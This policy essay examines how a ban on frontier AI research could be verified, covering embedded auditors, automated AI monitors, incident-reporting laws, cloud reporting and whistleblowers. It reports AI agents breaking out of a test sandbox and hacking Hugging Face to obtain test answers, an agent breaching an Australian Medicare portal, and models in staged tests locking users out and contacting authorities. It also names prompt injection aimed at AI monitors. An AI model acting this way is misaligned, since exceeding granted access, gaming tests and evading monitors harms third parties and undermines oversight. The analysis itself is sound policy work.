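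It would miss anyone who switched to a personal laptop or a sheet of paper. To prevent this, Scher proposes a controlled workplace, like the secure rooms where officials read classified documents. Staff would have no personal devices there, and inspectors could check entry records and network traffic. He ranks this last among his twelve measures for declared organisations. Even this would not stop employees from thinking about the problem at home.

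Human auditors can use judgement that software lacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for selected AI organisations. An auditor might notice that a safety team had stopped producing safety results, or that several engineers no longer attended the meetings for their official project. Auditors are suited to known companies, which have an address and a staff list. They can't monitor a secret laboratory, and a determined company could hide its prohibited work from them.

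### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The arrangement is voluntary, and the evaluators assess the risks of AI models rather than look for banned research. It is still the closest thing to a trial of embedded auditors at AI companies.

In the first long placement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on compute, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

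The evaluators learned things that outsiders could not. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

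METR has had limited freedom to publish its evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes older terms under which Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither in that case. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether redactions affected them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

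Auditors under the MIRI draft would report to governments, so a company's redactions wouldn't keep evidence from the people enforcing the ban. But Anthropic redacts details that could speed up a competitor, and that reason would apply even more strongly under a research ban, which tries to contain the same details. The draft's auditors would come from the United States and China, and they would have to learn a prohibited method to recognise it. Governments would therefore want to limit what auditors wrote down, and the public would have to trust conclusions that it couldn't check.

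OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, and in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other groups, including the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement that is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff in advance, decides whether to grant requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

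The rules on talking to employees matter most for a ban. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four groups, without prior approval, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

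Under these terms, if an engineer wanted to tell an auditor that another team was working on a banned training method, the company would find out about the conversation before the auditor heard the details. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such placements and that it expects to deepen the placements. Relations with Apollo have since worsened. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

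A law could give auditors the access that these evaluators lack, including private interviews and internal messages. This would make them much better at finding banned projects, but they would be reading the daily conversations of thousands of people. They would also need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Under a ban, auditors would have a narrower question to answer, whether a project is prohibited, but the answer would still often depend on judgement.

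### Interviews, searches and stings

People running covert projects don't submit plans or admit auditors, so the methods for finding these projects focus on individuals. Interviews are the mildest of these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit, and a researcher who has to account for the past year may contradict a colleague or reveal an unexplained absence. A state that runs a secret project can prepare its researchers for the questions or keep them away from inspectors.

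Scher suggests adding polygraphs, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require for all their personnel even though scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose 10,000 researchers take the test and 20 of them work on a secret project. If the test detects 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent, it will flag 16 members of the project and 998 innocent people. Scher argues that even a weak signal can justify a closer look. In this example, however, more than 98% of the people flagged for a closer look would be innocent, and four members of the project would pass.

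A search warrant affects fewer people, because investigators need grounds for suspicion first. It is the strongest tool against a small independent group, which may keep its notes and code on a few computers. It works less well against a state, because local officials may warn the target or refuse to act. Scher suggests an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

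He also points to the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. Perhaps its existence is enough to deter cheating, but governments may also hesitate to make a public accusation that could expose their intelligence sources or prove wrong.

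That record is discouraging for a research ban. A chemical weapons plant contains equipment and residues that are hard to remove quickly, whereas a research team could carry its most important evidence out of the building on a drive. The treaty version on the book's website also adds a political obstacle, because a majority of the Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the Executive Council.

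Stings exploit a covert project's need for outside help. Undercover officers could offer researchers a job on a secret project, or try to rent chips from owners who don't check how they will be used. The method works well against independent researchers and small chip owners. It can also deter people whom the police never approach, because anyone who receives a genuine offer has to consider that it might come from the police. A state project can avoid stings by recruiting from its own military laboratories. Stings may also catch people who would never have broken the law without the officer's offer.

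Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Intelligence agencies could intercept researchers' communications, question people close to them and search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Intelligence gathering is also the most intrusive method, because its targets don't know about it and can't object. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in tracking researchers, but argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously.

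### AI systems as monitors

AI could do much of the reading that human inspectors would otherwise do at declared organisations, and Scher considers this automated review the best way to monitor them. The system would review all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing the file.

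Suppose a company's engineers make 40,000 changes to their code each week, and the automated system wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. Inspectors would have about 400 false alarms to check, or 80 each working day, which a small team could handle. Nobody outside the company would see the other 39,600 changes. If inspectors read every change themselves, they would need a much larger staff and would see all 40,000.

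The privacy benefit depends on the reviewing AI working properly. Inspectors would have to confirm that it had examined every piece of code, including any that a team might try to keep out of the main system. The AI would also have to recognise new methods and resist manipulation, such as hidden instructions in the code meant to stop it from reporting a violation. Scher adds that the AI must not sabotage the verification.

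Authorities could apply similar checks to the use of finished models. Many AI companies already run classifiers, programs that sort prompts and outputs into permitted and prohibited uses, to catch, for example, requests for help with biological weapons. Adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier covered all of a company's traffic would be much harder. Users could also disguise a request, for example by asking for a faster way to train a weather model when they meant to use the method on something else.

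Automated review could also catch small groups that had escaped every other check. A group with a promising method and one server would eventually want to try it on a large cluster. If the cluster's owner has to submit all training code for review, the review would flag an unfamiliar algorithm. The group could avoid this only by finding enough unmonitored chips, so the effectiveness of automated review depends on how well the chip register tracks them.

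General-purpose models have also reported wrongdoing when nobody had set them up as monitors. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious misconduct by its users. When it had command-line access and a prompt urging it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. The tests were staged and gave the model unusual permissions, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would report someone in ordinary use.

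Reports of this kind would be a poor basis for enforcing a ban. A model usually has only one side of a story and can't visit the laboratory or question a colleague, and a malicious user could give it forged documents to get a rival into trouble. Researchers who feared that any AI assistant might report them could also stop using one for lawful work close to what the ban prohibits. A classifier with a published rule, followed by human review, at least gives users some idea of what will trigger a report.

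### When machines do the research

AI systems already do part of the work that a research ban would cover. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR considered both figures very uncertain. As AI does more of the research, inspectors will learn less from watching employees and more from watching the AI agents that write code and run experiments.

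That shift removes some objections to surveillance. An AI agent has no home or family life for inspectors to intrude on, and a company can record every command the agent issues without following a person around.

Replacing researchers with agents protects privacy inside an AI company, especially when the agents work with little human direction. But when a scientist talks through a half-formed idea with a model, the prompts are the scientist's own thoughts, which might once have stayed in a notebook. A classifier that reads those prompts monitors the scientist as much as the model. Monitoring everyone who uses AI to think about research would therefore reduce privacy.

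Detection becomes harder in either case, because most methods for finding covert projects depend on skilled people being scarce. A model can be copied in minutes, and smaller ones run on consumer hardware. A project staffed by copies of a model would have no specialists leaving their jobs, no recruits for an undercover officer to approach and few people for inspectors to interview. Its chips would be the main clue left, which adds to the danger of secret data centres. Scher already considers these the most difficult challenge.

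Scher suggests preventing models that can do AI research from being built or spreading. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research skill. However, testers can't currently determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and company security probably wouldn't stop a capable state from stealing one. Chips could also be designed to block unapproved models, but the closest precedent is copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record.

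Restrictions on building models that considerably speed up AI research would work best if they began before such models existed, but METR's findings suggest that leading companies already have them. A pause that left these models in service would therefore require monitoring their use from the first day.

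## Mandatory reporting by companies and individuals

Mandatory reporting requires people who know about AI projects to tell the authorities and penalizes those who don't, which would leave inspectors with less to search for. Governments could require companies to report on themselves, suppliers to report on their customers, or individuals to report on their colleagues. California has adopted a reporting requirement for companies, and the US government once proposed one for suppliers, but no AI law appears to require individuals to report their colleagues.

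### Companies reporting on themselves

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks what they disclose.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether the company was using the model internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their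 internal use of models, by default every three months.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules.

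Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice gives companies between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

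| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

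For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's would be less than half an hour's revenue.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

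The fourth category applies, even if no one is injured, when a model has used deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents may have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They find it much harder to show that the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk. A California official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to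 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Under this definition, a company must therefore decide whether a model deceived it, and how much more dangerous that makes the model, before it has to tell anyone. Answering those questions usually takes the kind of investigation that a report should start. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

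It is also hard to tell whether companies obey the current rule. Their reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are failing to report.

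### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows how long disclosure can take without an effective reporting duty. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it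 took 'way too long'*.

If SB 53 had covered this breach, the 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the time between the breach and its discovery, which was up to 54 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to keep logs and review them.

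SB 53 probably did not cover the breach, since nobody was injured and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. European law is less clear, because the AI Act's definition depends on serious harm but the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Even if California had received a report, Australia might not have heard about it. The statute lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim. The Australian government's own handling also added delay, so a faster report would have helped only if the recipient had been ready to act on it.

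### Subpoenas

Regulators can also demand information instead of waiting for a report. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios's source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

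The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, so it can ask about events that California's SB 53 doesn't define as incidents, and about matters that companies have kept from voluntary investigators. For example, when OpenAI let METR and the research group Redwood Research study the Hugging Face hack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

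But the FTC had to know there was something to ask about. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), its probe came amid scrutiny of incidents the companies had previously kept to themselves. The subpoenas went out almost four months after the Medicare breach and three months after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. A regulator can learn from reports where to look and then use subpoenas to obtain the details, but a subpoena is a poor way to discover a project that nobody suspects exists.

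### Rewriting the duty for a ban

None of these laws would require a company to report a banned training run as an incident, because the run might finish without hurting anyone, deceiving anyone or causing a security failure. Even a much broader definition of an incident would not cover such a run.

California may soon broaden its law, SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, the state published recommendations, not yet law, that include wider incident reporting and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap AI systems' work on their own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such a cap would come close to a partial research ban, and officials could enforce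 it only if companies reported ordinary research activity.

To support a training ban, companies should have to declare their chips and every planned training run above a set size, whether or not anything goes wrong. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed a similar duty on developers of the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The MIRI draft goes further and requires approval before mid-sized runs start.

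Honest companies would then know exactly what to report, while a company that had broken the ban would have to either admit to the crime or commit a second one by not reporting it. Prosecutors could prove the second offence from a record of chip use and a missing declaration.

The penalties would have to be much higher than California's. Suppose a company expects to make $50 million from a secret run and would have to cancel it if it told the authorities. A $1 million fine would leave a $49 million profit even if officials caught every such run.

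### Cloud providers reporting on their customers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These providers know who is paying and how much computing each customer uses, and they usually have less to gain than the customer from hiding a banned run.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers report certain training runs by foreign customers. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that the rule covered large models with capabilities that could help with malicious hacking. Providers would generally have had 15 days to report the existence of a run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Because the rule relied on emergency economic powers, a violation could have brought a civil fine of more than $360,000 or twice the value of the transaction,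 and a wilful violation could have brought up to 20 years in prison.

The department had not finished the rule when the Trump administration revoked the order on which its training-run provisions were based. An order from Trump's first term supported separate requirements to check foreign customers' identities but did not require reports on AI training.

Besides the constitutional objections Lu raises, the draft had a practical flaw: it required providers to judge what a customer's model might be able to do, which they often can't see enough to tell. Customers of all three big providers can encrypt their data and keep the keys, and can use hardware that hides data from the provider while a program is running. A provider can count the chips and hours a customer uses without knowing whether the customer is training a hacking tool or a weather model.

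Counting each customer's chip-hours may be nearly enough to enforce a training ban. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. A provider could report every customer, domestic or foreign, who passed that figure, and investigators could then find out what the chips were doing. Some customers would only be running finished models, so a report would justify an inquiry but would not prove an offence.

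A customer could stay below the limit by dividing a training run among ten providers, though this would make training less efficient. To detect this, the government would have to add up reports on the same customer, and providers would have to check who controlled each account.

The duty would not cover anyone who owns their chips, including a secret state project. It would also be weak where a company both trains models and runs a cloud service, as Google does, because the company would be reporting on itself. For these companies, independent evidence would come from chip makers and electricity suppliers.

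### The experience of banks

Banks have reported on their customers in this way for decades. An American bank must file a suspicious-activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or is designed to evade the rules. It usually has 30 days from detection to file, and it is not allowed to tell the customer. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

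Investigators contact banks about only a small share of their reports. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large institutions that had filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median institution, law enforcement asked about 4% of the reports it had filed. Banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and the figure leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, the US Government Accountability Office found that about 72% of staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The database can therefore be valuable even though investigators never ask banks about most of the reports in it.

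The economist Előd Takáts explained why the volume of reports grows in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank faces large fines if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but reporting an innocent one costs it almost nothing. It therefore reports customers it barely suspects, and investigators can no longer tell which reports the bank takes seriously. Takáts suggested lowering the fines for missed cases and charging banks a fee for each report.

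A cloud provider would have the same incentive. Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare, and the provider is always fined $10 million if it misses a banned run. Reporting then costs less on average than not reporting whenever the chance that a customer is breaking the law exceeds 200 in 10 million, or one in 50,000, as it would for nearly every large customer.

A limit based on chip-hours avoids much of this problem, because the provider doesn't have to decide who looks suspicious. It also caps the number of reports. If cloud companies rented out a million H100s around the clock, they would sell 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. At most about 12,600 customers could use 700,000 hours each, which is few enough for a modest agency to check.

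A research ban would require far more reports. The limit would have to fall to about 700 chip-hours to cover even the larger half of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue. The same million chips could then generate as many as 12.6 million reports a year, nearly three times the number American financial firms file, and most would concern ordinary business.

### Individuals reporting on colleagues

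Small experiments leave few records with suppliers, but colleagues may know about them. No AI law appears to require an individual to report a colleague. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place the duty to report on developers and allow members of the public to report, while Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds the companies that provide models. The whistleblower clauses in such laws protect employees who choose to speak. US federal law punishes a person who knows of a serious crime and actively conceals it, but staying silent is generally legal.

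The closest precedent with good evidence is mandatory reporting of child abuse. Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse to a child protection agency or the police, often immediately or within a day or two. Some states extend the duty to all adults. Failure to report is usually a minor crime, punishable by a fine or a short jail term, and people who report in good faith are immune from lawsuits.

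Mandatory reporting can uncover more real cases. In 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) found that average annual reports from these groups rose from 662 to 2,448, while confirmed cases rose from 160 to 327. But the share of reports that investigators confirmed fell from 24% to 13%, and only about 9% of the additional reports led to an additional confirmed case.

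Requiring everyone to report seems to achieve less. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) compared American states and found no higher rate of confirmed child physical abuse where all adults had to report, and each report was less likely to be confirmed. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the wider duty caused the difference.

Pennsylvania widened its list of mandated reporters at the end of 2014, after a scandal over an abusive university football coach. Reports rose from about 29,300 in 2014 to 40,600 in 2015, and confirmed cases rose from about 3,300 to 4,200. That is fewer than one additional confirmed case for every ten additional reports, much as in Western Australia. Pennsylvania also broadened its legal definition of abuse at the same time, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the new reporters.

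AI researchers would probably report less accurately than teachers or doctors. A doctor can examine a child's injury and compare it with the parent's explanation. A researcher who sees an unfamiliar training method on a colleague's screen may not be able to tell whether it would help a frontier model.

A duty to report could also discourage people who were slow to act from reporting at all. Suppose an engineer notices something odd in March, says nothing, and becomes certain in June. If the law required a report in March, reporting in June would mean confessing to an offence. An amnesty for late reports would reduce this problem, but it would also weaken the incentive to report promptly.

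### Which duties would help enforce a ban

A duty on companies to declare their chips and training runs would help a training ban most, especially if suppliers had to report separately. Suppose a company declares training runs that used 300,000 chip-hours, but its cloud provider reports supplying it with two million. Inspectors would know to visit the company and ask about the other 1.7 million. To avoid detection, the company would need the provider to lie too, and the provider would risk a penalty to protect another company's profit.

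Both duties work only on businesses that the authorities can identify, and they would reveal little about research on a few chips. A general duty on individuals would reach further. It would probably uncover some violations, as the Australian figures suggest, but also produce many mistaken reports about lawful work.

A narrower personal duty would avoid most of those mistakes. Each large developer could appoint an officer who signs its declarations and can be prosecuted for knowingly leaving out a run. American law already treats chief executives this way when they certify financial reports. The officer would have authority to inspect the records and would answer for facts such as chip-hours. Other employees could decide for themselves whether to come forward.

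## Whistleblowers inside AI projects

A company that deliberately breaks a ban won't declare its training run, and a secret state project has no domestic authority to report to. But the people working on either project know about it, and some may object. Scher therefore puts whistleblowers first among his mechanisms for finding covert projects, and Baker and colleagues include them as one of six layers of checks.

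Insiders can report things that instruments miss. For example, an engineer who forged a training log can reveal the forgery, which a power meter can't show. Insiders also protect the technical checks, because a state that wanted to tamper with its own chips would need people to do it, and those people could report it. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally takes several rounds of approval and leaves a paper trail.

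Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and accountants. Baker and colleagues still rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

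### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each of them independently has a probability q of reporting it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table shows the result for three values of q.

| People who know | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
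| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (q = 1%), a report within a year becomes more likely than not once 69 people know. The chance of a report also grows over time. If 100 people know and q is only 0.1%, it is 10% in one year but 39% over five.

These figures are too optimistic if people's decisions are linked. Suppose there is an even chance that a project's leaders have persuaded everyone that the work is a patriotic duty, so nobody reports, and that otherwise each person's chance of reporting, q, is 2%. The average q is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 1,000 people is 50% instead of over 99.9%. Adding staff barely raises that chance, because leaders who have persuaded everyone else will have persuaded the new staff too. People may also stay silent because each expects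 somebody else to speak. But one disclosure can encourage several more.

A violator could also pick a small team, vet its members carefully and watch them afterwards. If vetting selects 100 people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting in a year (q) instead of 1%, the chance of at least one report that year falls from 63% to 10%.

Only staff who know that the work breaks the rules count towards n. If a laboratory employs 1,000 people but tells only 20 of them what the project is for, the chance of a report is 18% when q is 1%. The other 980 may still know something useful without realising it. A technician might remember that a cluster ran at full load for six months when the company declared two, and inspectors could discover the difference by asking.

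AI also reduces the number of people a project needs. If ten engineers with AI agents can do the work of 100, the chance of a report falls from 63% to 10%. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, a project will still need some people, including managers, data-centre staff and those who oversee the AI. They also suggest training the AIs that do the engineering to report violations. A project's leaders could remove that training, but they would probably need people to do it, and those people could report the removal.

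### Insiders on secret weapons programmes

Nobody has measured q for a banned AI project. Past weapons programmes suggest that it can be far below 1%.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, said it employed about 30,000 people at its height. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account from a senior insider after he defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and told American officials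 much more.

If Biopreparat employed an average of 15,000 people over 15 years, they worked 225,000 person-years before Pasechnik's report. One report in that time gives a q of about 0.0004%, and at that rate a project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.4% chance of exposure each year. This is only a rough lower estimate. Many employees knew only a cover story, and few could travel abroad or contact a foreign government safely, so the number of people in a position to report was much smaller than 15,000.

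Even a defector with Pasechnik's knowledge couldn't end the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders privately in 1990, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991, where its hosts concealed what they could. Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in 1992.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, took a different route. He secretly photographed the plant and gave the pictures to *The Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. By that account, about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter the underground building where the secret work was done. If that many people had access throughout 20 years of operation, his was one disclosure in about 3,000 person-years. That puts q, the chance that a given insider reports in a given year, at about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 insiders would have about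 a 3% chance of producing a report each year.

Before the article based on Vanunu's evidence appeared, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His evidence persuaded outside experts that Israel had far more warheads than they had thought, but no government made Israel give them up. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States had known about the Dimona site since 1960.

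Inspectors found North Korea's undeclared plutonium without help from a defector. In 1992, they took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and chemical analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs also pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to the sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Baker and colleagues, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

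A small group working on a training method may leave inspectors nothing to sample, so insiders matter most in the projects with the fewest people.

A report also has to lead to action. If q is 1% but only one report in ten leads to an inspection, 100 insiders give a 10% chance of an inspection each year, not 63%. The insider has to recognise the violation, find a safe way to report it and reach somebody with the power to investigate. Most people will want to know beforehand whether they will keep their job, savings and freedom. Some governments also offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for tips about financial crime.

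### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

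Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 without signing. He expected to lose nearly $2 million in shares, about 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed this publicly on 11 May, and the news site Vox published an investigation six days later. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and said it would release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman said he hadn't known that the company could take back shares. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions.

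This episode gives another rough estimate of q. If an average of 250 people knew about the clause over seven years, one disclosure implies a q of about 0.06%, and a group of 100 would have a 6% chance of producing a report each year. People might be more willing to report a banned project, because a dangerous AI system is much more alarming than a contract clause. But staff on a secret state project could go to prison for reporting it, whereas OpenAI's former employees risked losing money.

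In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The letter asked companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and stop enforcing agreements that prevent it. It also asked them not to punish employees who disclose confidential information about risks. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. According to AIWI, no result of the complaint is public.

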